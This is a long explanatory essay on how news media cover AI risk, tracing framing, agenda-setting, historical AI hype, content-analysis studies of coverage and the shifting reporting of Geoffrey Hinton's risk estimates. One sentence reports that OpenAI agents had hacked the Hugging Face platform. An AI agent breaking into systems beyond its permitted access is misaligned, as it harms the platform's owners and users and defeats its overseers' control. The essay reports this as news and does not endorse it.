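# How the press reports AI risk and the changing views of prominent thinkers

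## What counts as AI risk, and how it became a news subject

News coverage of AI risk covers the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) causes now or could cause later, from biased software to human extinction. Much of it is about people, such as a scientist who gives a warning, a researcher who resigns, or an executive who shortens a forecast by several years. Few readers will look at the papers behind these opinions, so most rely mainly on the news stories.

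In a typical case from September 2026, Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, on his podcast about an estimate by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reported the exchange for the news site Axios and gave Hinton's estimate as a 10–20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang answered that the figure was "not grounded on science". Scribner added that Hinton had already told CNN that such numbers amount to a "wild guess". Readers of the story would learn that two famous men disagree, but not what counts as collapse, by when it might come, how Hinton arrived at the number, or how much weight to give an objection from a man whose company sells the chips that AI runs on.

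### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The latter includes futures in which people survive but never regain control of their affairs. Present harms are the ones AI already causes, such as discrimination by automated decisions, fraud with faked voices, or the strain that data centers put on local power supplies. A person can worry about both, although news stories often present them as competing concerns.

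Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, so two people who give different dates for AGI may be forecasting different things. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The idea is older than the current industry. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Muehlhauser (2016) found the passage while collecting early AI forecasts for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project.

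In this debate, a timeline is a person's forecast of when a stated AI milestone will arrive. In 1962 Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, but by 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years.

The last term, p(doom), is an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. People often give it without saying which catastrophe or by when, so writers supply those details differently. Scribner applied Hinton's 10–20% to societal collapse, while the commentator Andrew Doyle applied it to human extinction within thirty years.

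### The people

Hinton did early work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI. He has won a Nobel Prize, and the press calls him the "godfather of AI". Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for that work and also warns of catastrophe. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and was formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks such fears are badly mistaken. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2024 and then led the writing of *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued since the early 2000s that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds frontier AI and also warns about it. Huang, whose chips most of these companies buy, is the best-known optimist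 among the executives.

### Frames and agendas

Two ideas from media research help explain how the press treats these people. The first is framing, which Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. This promotes a certain view of the matter by defining a problem, diagnosing its cause, passing moral judgement or suggesting a remedy, though a text need not do all four.

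Articles about the same news can leave readers worried about different things, even if every fact in them is right. On 8 September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Two days later Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) promised readers "9 AI Experts Warning It Could Kill Us All Very Soon". It presents extinction as the problem and the experts as witnesses to be trusted. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, treated that week's alarm as the problem. For Lennard the harms that count are data centers and "AI war machines", and the people to blame are executives who get rich while the public looks elsewhere.

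Neither headline includes a remedy. Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at Fortune, complained that Coxon's warning as a whole leaves people anxious and without an answer to the question "What are we supposed to do about it?"

Entman's main evidence that framing affects people's choices is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was worded as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble. When the same option was worded as 400 deaths, 22% did. The effect is large, but it comes from two descriptions of the same outcome. Zeteo's headline and Lennard's differ in substance as well as wording, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of such headlines. Entman also cautioned that a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on the audience, since people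 bring their own settled ideas to what they read.

The second idea is agenda-setting, the hypothesis that people learn which issues are important from the amount and prominence of news coverage. Two journalism professors, McCombs and Shaw, published the first well-known test of it in 1972, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly decided how to vote, and asked what they were most concerned about, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they sorted the political content of nine news outlets into 15 categories. The correlation between the emphasis on the main issues in major news items and the voters' ranking of those issues was 0.967.

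McCombs and Shaw wrote that even such a high correlation did not prove their hypothesis. They had compared voters as a group with the media as a group, at one moment. Editors might have been following their readers' concerns, or both might have been following events. The study did support a modest view of media power, which they took from the political scientist Bernard Cohen: the press often fails to change opinions, but it is "stunningly successful" at deciding which subjects its readers think about.

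One evening in mid-September 2026, AI risk was the top story on the evening news of all three American networks, according to Bonilla (2026) in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, written for the conservative media-watch site NewsBusters. Bonilla accused ABC and NBC of "echoing hysterical fears" and praised CBS for letting viewers decide. Bonilla is a partisan judge of tone, and "hysterical" is itself a frame, but by this account the three newsrooms had the same agenda that evening and did not all use the same frame.

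### From the perceptron to the autumn of 2026

Individual researchers were making news with predictions about thinking machines well before anyone spoke of p(doom). In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a simple network of artificial neurons. The machine built on it, the Mark I, used 400 light sensors to sort images. The New York Times headline of 13 July was "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, complained that the popular press had shown the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited a more extreme headline from Oklahoma about a Navy-designed "Frankenstein Monster". By then he insisted that a perceptron was primarily a model of the brain, and that the press coverage had helped turn other scientists against the work.

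The complaint is fair but incomplete, because Rosenblatt (1958) had himself told readers of his laboratory's magazine that they were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". The publisher's description of a recent book on the perceptron, from the Open Book Collective, divides the blame among the project's funders, the press and the inventor. That seems right, since the claim was already exaggerated when it reached the newspapers, and they exaggerated it further.

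Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said he never made the forecast that Life magazine attributed to him in 1970. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) describes a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute and reports Minsky saying "with quiet certitude" that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away. Colleagues thought this somewhat wishful and suggested 15 years. The article also includes a warning that would fit in today's coverage. Darrach quotes Minsky as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back, and "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

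Muehlhauser traced what happened next:

- Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, reported that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations in the article.
- Daniel Crevier's 1993 history has Minsky "vehemently" denying the three-to-eight-year forecast on seeing it in print.
- In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up".

Darrach's other errors make the denial easier to believe. He misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot, suitably equipped, could travel about the moon for months, but according to Crevier it could barely navigate a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a scientist on the project, told McCorduck that the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach.

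Even so, Minsky was not a cautious forecaster. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He later said he had believed in a range of four to four hundred years, but this is hard to check, and Muehlhauser found no trace of it before 1981. The safest reading is that Minsky was optimistic but may never have given the famous numbers. Those numbers also did not represent the field's views. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

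Accurate quotations can also mislead. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". People have repeated the line ever since as an example of early hype. Muehlhauser checked the passage and found that Simon went on to list kinds of work in which people would keep an economic advantage, including some manual jobs and face-to-face services.

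In December 2014, the BBC interviewed Stephen Hawking, a physicist who did no research in AI, about a new version of the software that let him speak. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* opens with his view that efforts to create thinking machines threaten our existence, and quotes him as saying that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The article also explains that he was answering a question about his speech technology, and quotes Rollo Carpenter, the creator of a chatbot, who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time".

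The BBC paraphrased Hawking's praise for existing AI lower down in its text. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) put the praise and the warning together, quoting him as saying that primitive AI had "proved very useful" before he turned, with a "But I think", to the danger. It also added a comparison with the *Terminator* films. A second BBC item, *Stephen Hawking*, mentioned the end of the human race in its title, above a summary in which he spoke of "many benefits" and "some risks". Nobody misquoted Hawking, and he plainly thought the danger was real, but editors chose how much of the rest a hurried reader would see.

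Stories about AI risk came and went until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI then became a regular beat, and people warning about its risks could point to a product that readers could try. Hinton left Google in 2023 and began speaking publicly about the danger, and open letters that year gave reporters long lists of eminent signatories. Even so, Fortune (2026) judged that much of the public saw the turmoil at OpenAI as an internal corporate story when two senior safety-minded researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024.

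Coxon's resignation, by contrast, drew wide attention. PBS News Hour put the post at more than 70 million views the next day, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put it at over 110 million. Forlini put it above 150 million by 10 September. These figures count how often X, the social network, displayed the post, so fewer people saw it. Axios wrote that millions were discovering that leading researchers "routinely debate and calculate the risk of human extinction", which those researchers had been doing openly for years.

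Fortune argues that this resignation drew more attention than earlier ones because the public had changed. Polls first found majority opposition to data centers in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said it was not a good thing to build them rapidly. On this view, people already resented the industry, and the warning gave them something larger to object to. This is plausible, but only the timing supports it, and other things had also changed. BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* notes that OpenAI agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which made the fears less abstract. Two of Coxon's colleagues who still worked at Anthropic also publicly backed parts of the warning.

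Within two weeks journalists were writing about the coverage itself. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, told Irish Times readers that the coverage left them "uncomfortably short on answers". Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, was much angrier and accused the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. The accusation does not fit Axios's account, which was about the odds researchers give to a future catastrophe, but Bode has a better case against some of the shorter versions.

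### Between the speaker and the reader

Several people shape a view before it reaches a reader. It starts as a private judgement, usually vaguer than what gets printed. The speaker puts it into words for a particular occasion, which affects what they say. Hawking was answering a question about his speech software, and Huang was answering one about another man's number. A reporter chooses whom to quote and which sentence to use. At some point, the speaker or the reporter turns a loose judgement into a percentage or a date. An editor writes the headline, decides how to frame the story, and may suggest a motive for the warning or dismissal. Other outlets then shorten what the first one published. If the speaker later changes their mind, that becomes a new story, and few of its readers will have the old one to compare it with.

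Coxon's case shows how quickly a warning can become news. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), agreed with the warning and gave his own estimate, which Fortune (2026) quoted: "I personally think it is greater than 10 percent within the next decade." Nine days after Coxon's resignation, Brown (2026) reported in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that, according to people in the industry, AI "could exterminate humanity within the decade". Brown's report was for Scripps News, which supplies local television stations across the United States.

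The sentence still says "could", so it is not false. But it omits Hubinger's number and the words "I personally think", and viewers cannot tell whether the decade ends around 2030, as Coxon's does, or in 2036, as Hubinger's does. How viewers interpret it depends partly on what they already thought of AI companies.

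## Which risks and whose voices reach the news

Hawking's interview and Coxon's resignation show what can happen to a view when the press reports it, but not how often it happens. To find out, media researchers use content analysis, in which they sample articles, code each one by fixed rules, and count the results. Much of this work bears on a long-running dispute over whether the press frightens people about AI or promotes it. Both sides can cite figures, partly because the studies sampled different outlets in different years and did not all count the same thing.

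### Before ChatGPT

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched the more than three million articles that the New York Times published from January 1986 to mid-2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers rated how pessimistic or optimistic each paragraph was and marked any hopes or fears from a fixed list that appeared in it.

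Coverage of AI fell to its lowest level in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009, soon after a front-page story about a meeting on AI's long-term future that Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, had co-chaired. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, but the fears changed. Worry that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, during a slump in the field. By the 2010s, the share of AI articles that mentioned people losing control of AI was more than three times its 1980s level, and "doomsday" had become one of the newspaper's subject keywords most closely associated with AI.

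The evidence for the tripling is thin. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in the whole period, fewer than eight a year. Because there were so few cases, they counted a fear as present if only one of the three workers marked it. When they tested this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, 19% of the labels were wrong. Their best support for the trend is that a program trained on the workers' labels found a similar one in posts on the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015.

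*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen and Nielsen from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets. These were the Telegraph, the Daily Mail and its website, the Guardian, HuffPost, the BBC and the UK edition of Wired, according to *Making Robots Public* (2019), a Wolfson College, Cambridge, notice for a talk by Brennen. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives. Of the unique sources, 33% came from industry and 17% from universities. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

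The 33% is a share of unique sources, so it shows what kinds of people journalists consult, not how many articles depend on them. But the press release for the study, Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), reported that a third of *articles* "were based on industry sources". The true share of articles could be higher or lower.

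### Which dangers

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They used 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail, Forbes and the Times of India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, though the abstract describes the rise as tenfold.

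The researchers then ran the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI through a program that labels semantic frames. A semantic frame is a type of situation with set roles, a much narrower idea than Entman's. The verb "warn", for example, signals a Warning frame, whose roles include a speaker and a topic. The team chose frames related to danger, including deception, weapons and crime. The share of articles containing at least one of these frames rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT to 44.8% afterwards, and the Warning frame became three times as common relative to other frames.

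Two annotators also read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. The share in which AI itself was the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% by one annotator's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. The researchers attributed the growth mainly to specific abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in school exams. The share of sentences describing vague threats, with no explanation of how the harm would happen, roughly doubled to around 30%.

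Part of this shift may reflect a change in which outlets were publishing. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample date from before the launch, and the five Indian sites had published very little by then, so the two halves contain different mixes of outlets. Hinton also left Google during the second half. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change, and the hand-coded sentences are stronger evidence of a darker tone than of any single cause for it.

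The broadest count of how much AI coverage deals with existential risk is in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025). They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify negative effects of AI in the articles, summarize each effect in a sentence, and sort the sentences into categories. It found negative effects in 16,312 articles, each of which could fall into several categories.

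| Category | Examples | Share of articles that report a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, toxic speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
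| Environmental | Carbon emissions, damage from mining | 1.9% |

Existential risk ranks fifth of six, at 7.2% of the articles that report some harm, or roughly 1,180 articles. That is about 2.8% of all the AI articles the researchers collected.

The ranking is approximate. Allaham and colleagues began with twelve categories and kept the six for which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases that human coders had found. Existential risk is therefore fifth among those six, but not necessarily among all the risks the press reports. On a test set of 1,060 summaries, the model's F1 score, which combines how many of its labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds, was 0.60 out of a possible 1. The researchers judged that many of the mismatches were defensible second choices, but that 14.6% of the summaries were in a plainly wrong category. Errors on that scale could easily swap existential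 risk with content safety, which is only one percentage point above it, but could hardly lift it to the level of job losses and political deception.

Existential risk took up a larger share in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%). Among regions, its share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, examines such differences more closely in 12,385 articles reporting harms in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Its articles come from the same news database and the same months, so agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation. The coding was better in the 2025 paper, in which GPT-4o used a different set of seven categories and scored 0.90 on a test of 300 summaries.

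Coverage differed most between countries on socioeconomic and environmental harms, which appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but 25.1% of the Israeli ones. In Britain and Australia, the most common risk category was misuse by malicious actors, such as disinformation and cyberattacks.

In the American results, discrimination and toxic content featured in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones. The two groups covered different problems, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the right is more concerned about biased AI. Right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had shown the founding fathers as people of color, or that ChatGPT was skewed against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of color and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition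 error.

Coverage of AI safety, a category that included both extinction and ordinary malfunctions, showed a similar pattern. Left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots whose guardrails break easily, while right-leaning ones concentrated on mass harm or the end of humanity. The researchers noticed this by reading examples and did not count how often it occurred, and only 5.8% of the American articles came from right-leaning outlets. Still, it is consistent with the 27-country figures and does not fit well with the idea that it is mainly the liberal press that fears extinction.

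### Who gets quoted

*Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a Reuters Institute report by Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), looked at the 150 most cited AI scholars with university email addresses in Britain and the same number in the United States. It searched for their names in 114 major news outlets from September 1980 to September 2019. Ten people received 76.9% of the British mentions, and ten received 70% of the American ones. More than half of the scholars in each country had never appeared.

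The ten scholars whom other researchers cited most received only 7.5% of news mentions in Britain and 3.6% in the United States, so scientific standing did not explain who got the attention. Ties to a company were the strongest predictor. The 16% of scholars with such ties received 64.8% of the mentions. Companies have large press offices, but they also hire academics who are already famous, so the researchers cautioned that the publicity may sometimes come before the job.

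Interviews with British technology journalists add a more ordinary explanation. Reporters short of time go back to people who answer quickly and speak well. One said that journalists who find somebody with "a plausible manner" stick with them "for maybe too long". A tabloid reporter described taking quotes from other outlets' articles and rewriting the text around them. A scientist who gives one good interview may therefore be quoted in several newspapers they never spoke to.

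In early 2024 the New York Times was still relying heavily on industry voices. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed a sample of its AI articles from January to March. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Of the people mentioned, 61% worked in that industry and 3.5% came from civil society groups. Barakat also noticed that the articles tended to present company insiders simply as experts, but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Barakat does not give the sample size, so it is hard to know how much these percentages might change with a few more weeks of coverage.

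A count of sources by employer, like Barakat's, does not show what those sources said. It would group Amodei and Huang together because both run technology companies, although Amodei warns of catastrophe and Huang plays it down.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) linked articles' sources to their tone. It covers July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Three trained graduate students coded 208 articles with AI as a central topic: 60 from the New York Times, 48 from the Washington Post and 100 from the Wall Street Journal. The benefits of AI dominated in 46% of the articles and its costs in 37%.

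That slight tilt towards good news depends on the business paper, the Wall Street Journal, where benefits dominated in 58% of articles and costs in 27%. Across the other two papers, costs dominated in about 46% of articles and benefits in about 34%.

Coverage differed even more by type of source. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted no such people. University researchers describing their own systems counted as having a stake, and they too were noticeably positive. Costs were dominant in 56% of the articles that quoted former company employees, though there were only 32 such articles. Eight articles quoted activists.

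These figures do not prove that sources set the tone. Stories about product launches are more likely than stories about scandals to quote the people who made the product. Reporters also have some control over the tone, whoever they quote. Among New York Times articles that cited only interested parties, 38% still stressed drawbacks, because the journalists supplied the criticism themselves. At the Wall Street Journal the figure was 7%.

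Predictions of utopia or apocalypse were rare in that year's coverage. Most articles contained no hype, and complaints that AI had fallen short of its promises were more common than grand predictions. Over half discussed AI's technical shortcomings. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned mass unemployment, only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared. Two years later, the same newspapers covered AI very differently.

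### Alarmist or promotional

Many people who build AI think the press is against them. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reports that computer scientists complain in private about negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". In the Guardian, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University called media coverage of AI "sensationalised crap". The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt objects to what she calls the "AI panic". She says journalists emphasise claims about future extinction, which draws attention away from discrimination, inequality and environmental damage.

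The opposite complaint is that journalists repeat what companies tell them. The Pulitzer Center (2025) blames both industry and the media for promoting AI's revolutionary powers "without critical scrutiny". Nielsen, who was director of the Reuters Institute and had co-written its 2018 study, mostly agrees. He cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing", and a Canadian report that found few critical voices in the established media.

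Some of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different periods. Most of the research behind Nielsen's conclusion predates the boom in generative AI, and Ryazanov and colleagues found that the language of danger grew once the boom began. The earlier finding that coverage was cheerful may have been accurate at the time and since become outdated. But Barakat found that industry voices dominated the New York Times's coverage more than a year after ChatGPT appeared, so the tone seems to have darkened without companies losing much access. It is impossible to tell how much their access changed, because the two figures aren't comparable. The British 33% is a share of unique sources in six outlets, while Barakat's 67% is a share of the people quoted in one.

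The outlets studied also changed. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, the New York Times was the main source of data in six of the most comprehensive earlier studies. Their own study excluded it and the Washington Post because both charge for access. Comparing the older findings with the newer ones therefore partly means comparing a subscription newspaper with the Daily Mail, the BBC and the Times of India. Coverage can differ widely even among expensive American papers, as the gap between the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post in the year before ChatGPT shows.

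Researchers describe the coverage differently mainly because they count different things. Those who call it industry-led look at who speaks and what prompts the story, while those who call it alarmist look at what the story says. One article can fit both descriptions. Hubinger, who backed Coxon's warning, works for Anthropic. A story built around him would have an industry source in a count like Barakat's, and Weiss-Blatt could fairly call it another extinction headline. Vicsek and colleagues use the term "doomsday hype", from the scholar Clea Bourne, for talk that combines very high expectations of AI with an emphasis on catastrophe. Counting sources does not show whether companies gain from such warnings or what their motives are.

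Danger is also a much larger category than existential risk. A single sentence about a phishing email is enough to give an article a danger frame, which is how 44.8% of articles can have one while only 2.8% are about existential risk. The complaint about killer robots is wrong as a description of most coverage up to October 2024. Weiss-Blatt's version is more defensible because it is about prominence, and content analyses usually count a front-page story and a short item on page 20 as one article each. The three American networks that all led with AI risk on the same September evening in 2026 would have added only three items to a tally, although millions of people would have seen them. Headlines may also be more dramatic than the articles beneath them. Nielsen notes that early research on British headlines about generative AI found them swinging between great promise and "imminent and systemic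 dangers", which is closer to what Weiss-Blatt describes.

"Uncritical" is also too sweeping. Before ChatGPT, the New York Times and the Washington Post already stressed costs more often than benefits, and journalists added criticism that their sources had not offered. "Industry-led" is the best-supported part of either complaint, because the numbers bear it out for Britain in 2018 and New York in 2024, and for the scientists in the four decades before that.

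João Magalhães and Rik Smit think the argument about hype overlooks how the press presents AI's effects as inevitable. For an article in Digital Journalism, they studied the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found a recurring theme of "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI's effects are coming whatever anyone does, but nobody knows where they will lead. All three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães thinks this served the big technology companies even when it wasn't flattering, because it left little room for people who want to resist the technology altogether.

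The university's summary gives no counts, so it is unclear how common the theme was. It does point to an assumption that an optimism scale would miss. A company promising to transform the world and a scientist warning that AI could end it both expect very powerful AI to arrive. Someone who doubts this may get less space in either kind of story. *AI Hype in Journalism* (Dodds, Mine and colleagues, 2026) also treats hype as more than careless reporting, tracing it to the routines of journalism, the prestige of technical experts, and the vague promises of wealthy technologists.

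### What the counts leave out

Almost all of this evidence is in English. Both studies by Allaham and colleagues left out articles in other languages, even for countries such as India and South Africa, where many people get their news in those languages. They lost more articles to paywalls and dead links, retrieving about 26% of the articles they wanted for the 27-country study and 17.5% for the six-country one, so their results mainly describe what people can read for free. Two exceptions are Magalhães and Smit's work, which includes Dutch and Brazilian newspapers, and *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026), which compares English and Spanish news. The latter identifies six main narratives, including AI versus human, technology as business, and surveillance. A list of narratives doesn't show how common each one is, so it can't tell us whether Spanish-speaking readers encounter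 more or less alarm.

The most recent articles in the two large studies of risk date from October 2024, almost two years before Coxon resigned, so their counts also cannot settle arguments about current coverage. Existential risk may well take up more than 2.8% of AI coverage now, but that is a guess based on the events of 2026.

Few studies follow named people. A 2019 study by Brennen and colleagues does, but it started from academics with Google Scholar profiles, which excludes executives such as Musk and writers without university posts. It also counted mentions rather than opinions, so its results don't show whether a scholar warned of disaster or scoffed at it. A later review by Ryazanov and colleagues makes the study's main result unclear by crediting 70% of the coverage to the ten "most cited" scholars. That share went to the ten scholars whom journalists mentioned most, and the ten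 with the most academic citations received hardly any of the attention.

The people writing the stories are a small group too. The same review describes a study by Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman of 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets over 11 years. One reporter, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of them. The habits of a few regular writers and sources could therefore shape much of what readers learn about AI risk. These counts don't show what a particular scientist told a particular reporter, how the outlet worded it, or whether anyone went back when the scientist's opinion changed. Finding that out requires comparing the stories one at a time.

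## How a judgement about danger becomes a number in a headline

Geoffrey Hinton has publicly estimated the danger from AI many times, and reporters usually print the same figure, "10 to 20%", which makes his estimate useful for a story-by-story comparison. In interviews, however, he has applied that figure to different disasters and different periods, and he has said that it isn't quite his own opinion.

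### A rise, a fall or neither

In 2023, the year he left Google, Hinton put the chance that AI would have disastrous consequences for humanity at about 10%, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* ("Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang", 2026), an article on the Chinese web portal Phoenix (凤凰网). The article's wording does not necessarily mean extinction.

In December 2024 an interviewer on BBC Radio 4's Today programme asked Hinton whether he had changed his mind about the one-in-ten chance of an AI apocalypse. According to 凤凰网, he said he basically hadn't, then gave the figure as 10% to 20%. Sajid Javid, a former British chancellor who was in the conversation, pointed out that Hinton's estimate was going up. Hinton conceded that any change was upwards.

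The Guardian's headline was that Hinton had shortened the odds of AI wiping out humanity. Macao News (2024) also wrote that he had "shortened the odds", raising his earlier 10% to "as much as 20 percent". Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations* opened by saying that he believed the chances were growing. The stories had some basis, since 20% is higher than 10% and Hinton had half accepted Javid's remark. But he had begun by saying that his view was much the same, which few editors would consider news.

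Hinton had already given the 10–20% range in June 2024, six months before the December stories, in a recorded question-and-answer session with METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. If his estimate did widen, it had done so by then, and the December stories were reporting an old change.

JLW Newsletter's *What Are the Odds?* (2026) presents the same figure as good news, saying that Hinton started at roughly 50% in 2023 and then came down to 10–20%. It is a minor newsletter and a poor guide to what Hinton said in 2023, but the mistake is easy to make because he has used numbers around 50% for other things. In June 2024, the headline of a BNN Bloomberg (2024) interview gave his view that there was a 50-50 chance of AI outsmarting humanity. Being outsmarted would be a step towards catastrophe, but Hinton thinks people might survive it. If the two figures covered the same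 period, and if only an AI smarter than people could wipe them out, they would together imply a 20–40% chance of disaster once such an AI existed. A reader who took both figures as estimates of the chance of disaster would think he had changed his mind.

### Hinton's own view and everyone else's

Hinton gave his other large number at the METR session, where he said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He then offered 10–20% as a plausible figure that took into account "the opinions of everybody I know".

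Forecasters call the figure above 50% an independent impression, which is how the evidence looks to one person before they consider that others disagree. They call the 10–20% an all-things-considered estimate, which takes that disagreement into account. This adjustment is sensible because if able colleagues with the same evidence reach a much lower figure, they may have noticed something you missed.

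It matters whether a newspaper prints a scientist's own judgement or a figure adjusted for colleagues' opinions. Suppose one scientist privately thinks the risk is 60% and another thinks it is 2%. Out of respect for the second scientist's opinion, the first tells reporters 31%, while the second tells them 2%. Readers who average the published figures get 16.5%, although the scientists' own judgements average 31%, because the second scientist's doubts have been counted twice. Something like this may happen whenever Hinton's 10–20% appears beside a low figure from Yann LeCun, whose opinion Hinton had presumably already taken into account.

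People who share Hinton's fears have also shortened the remark. The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a page called "AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios" that quotes only Hinton's statement that the risk is more than 50%. The quotation is accurate, and an introductory line correctly labels it as his personal estimate. But readers of that page don't learn that he prefers to give a much lower number, or why, while most newspaper readers see only the lower number.

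### A guess and its critic

On 12 August 2026 Phil Mattingly interviewed Hinton for CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2026). Mattingly himself brought up the figure, reminding Hinton that he had spoken of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "will wipe out humanity", and asked whether anything had since made him pull back from the worst case.

Before answering, Hinton said that anyone who estimates probabilities like that "is really just making a wild guess", because the situation is so new that there is no good evidence to go on. He then said he had become "a little less scared" in the last year or so because of the idea that people might build AIs that care about us more than about themselves.

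Hinton therefore gave no new estimate on CNN. Mattingly had quoted an old figure, and the new part of Hinton's answer was mildly reassuring. Yet a month later Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that he had "more recently" put the number at 10–20%, followed by the "wild guess" quotation. In September Scribner, reporting Ezra Klein's podcast interview with Jensen Huang, called the figure Hinton's "recent estimate" and linked to the CNN transcript.

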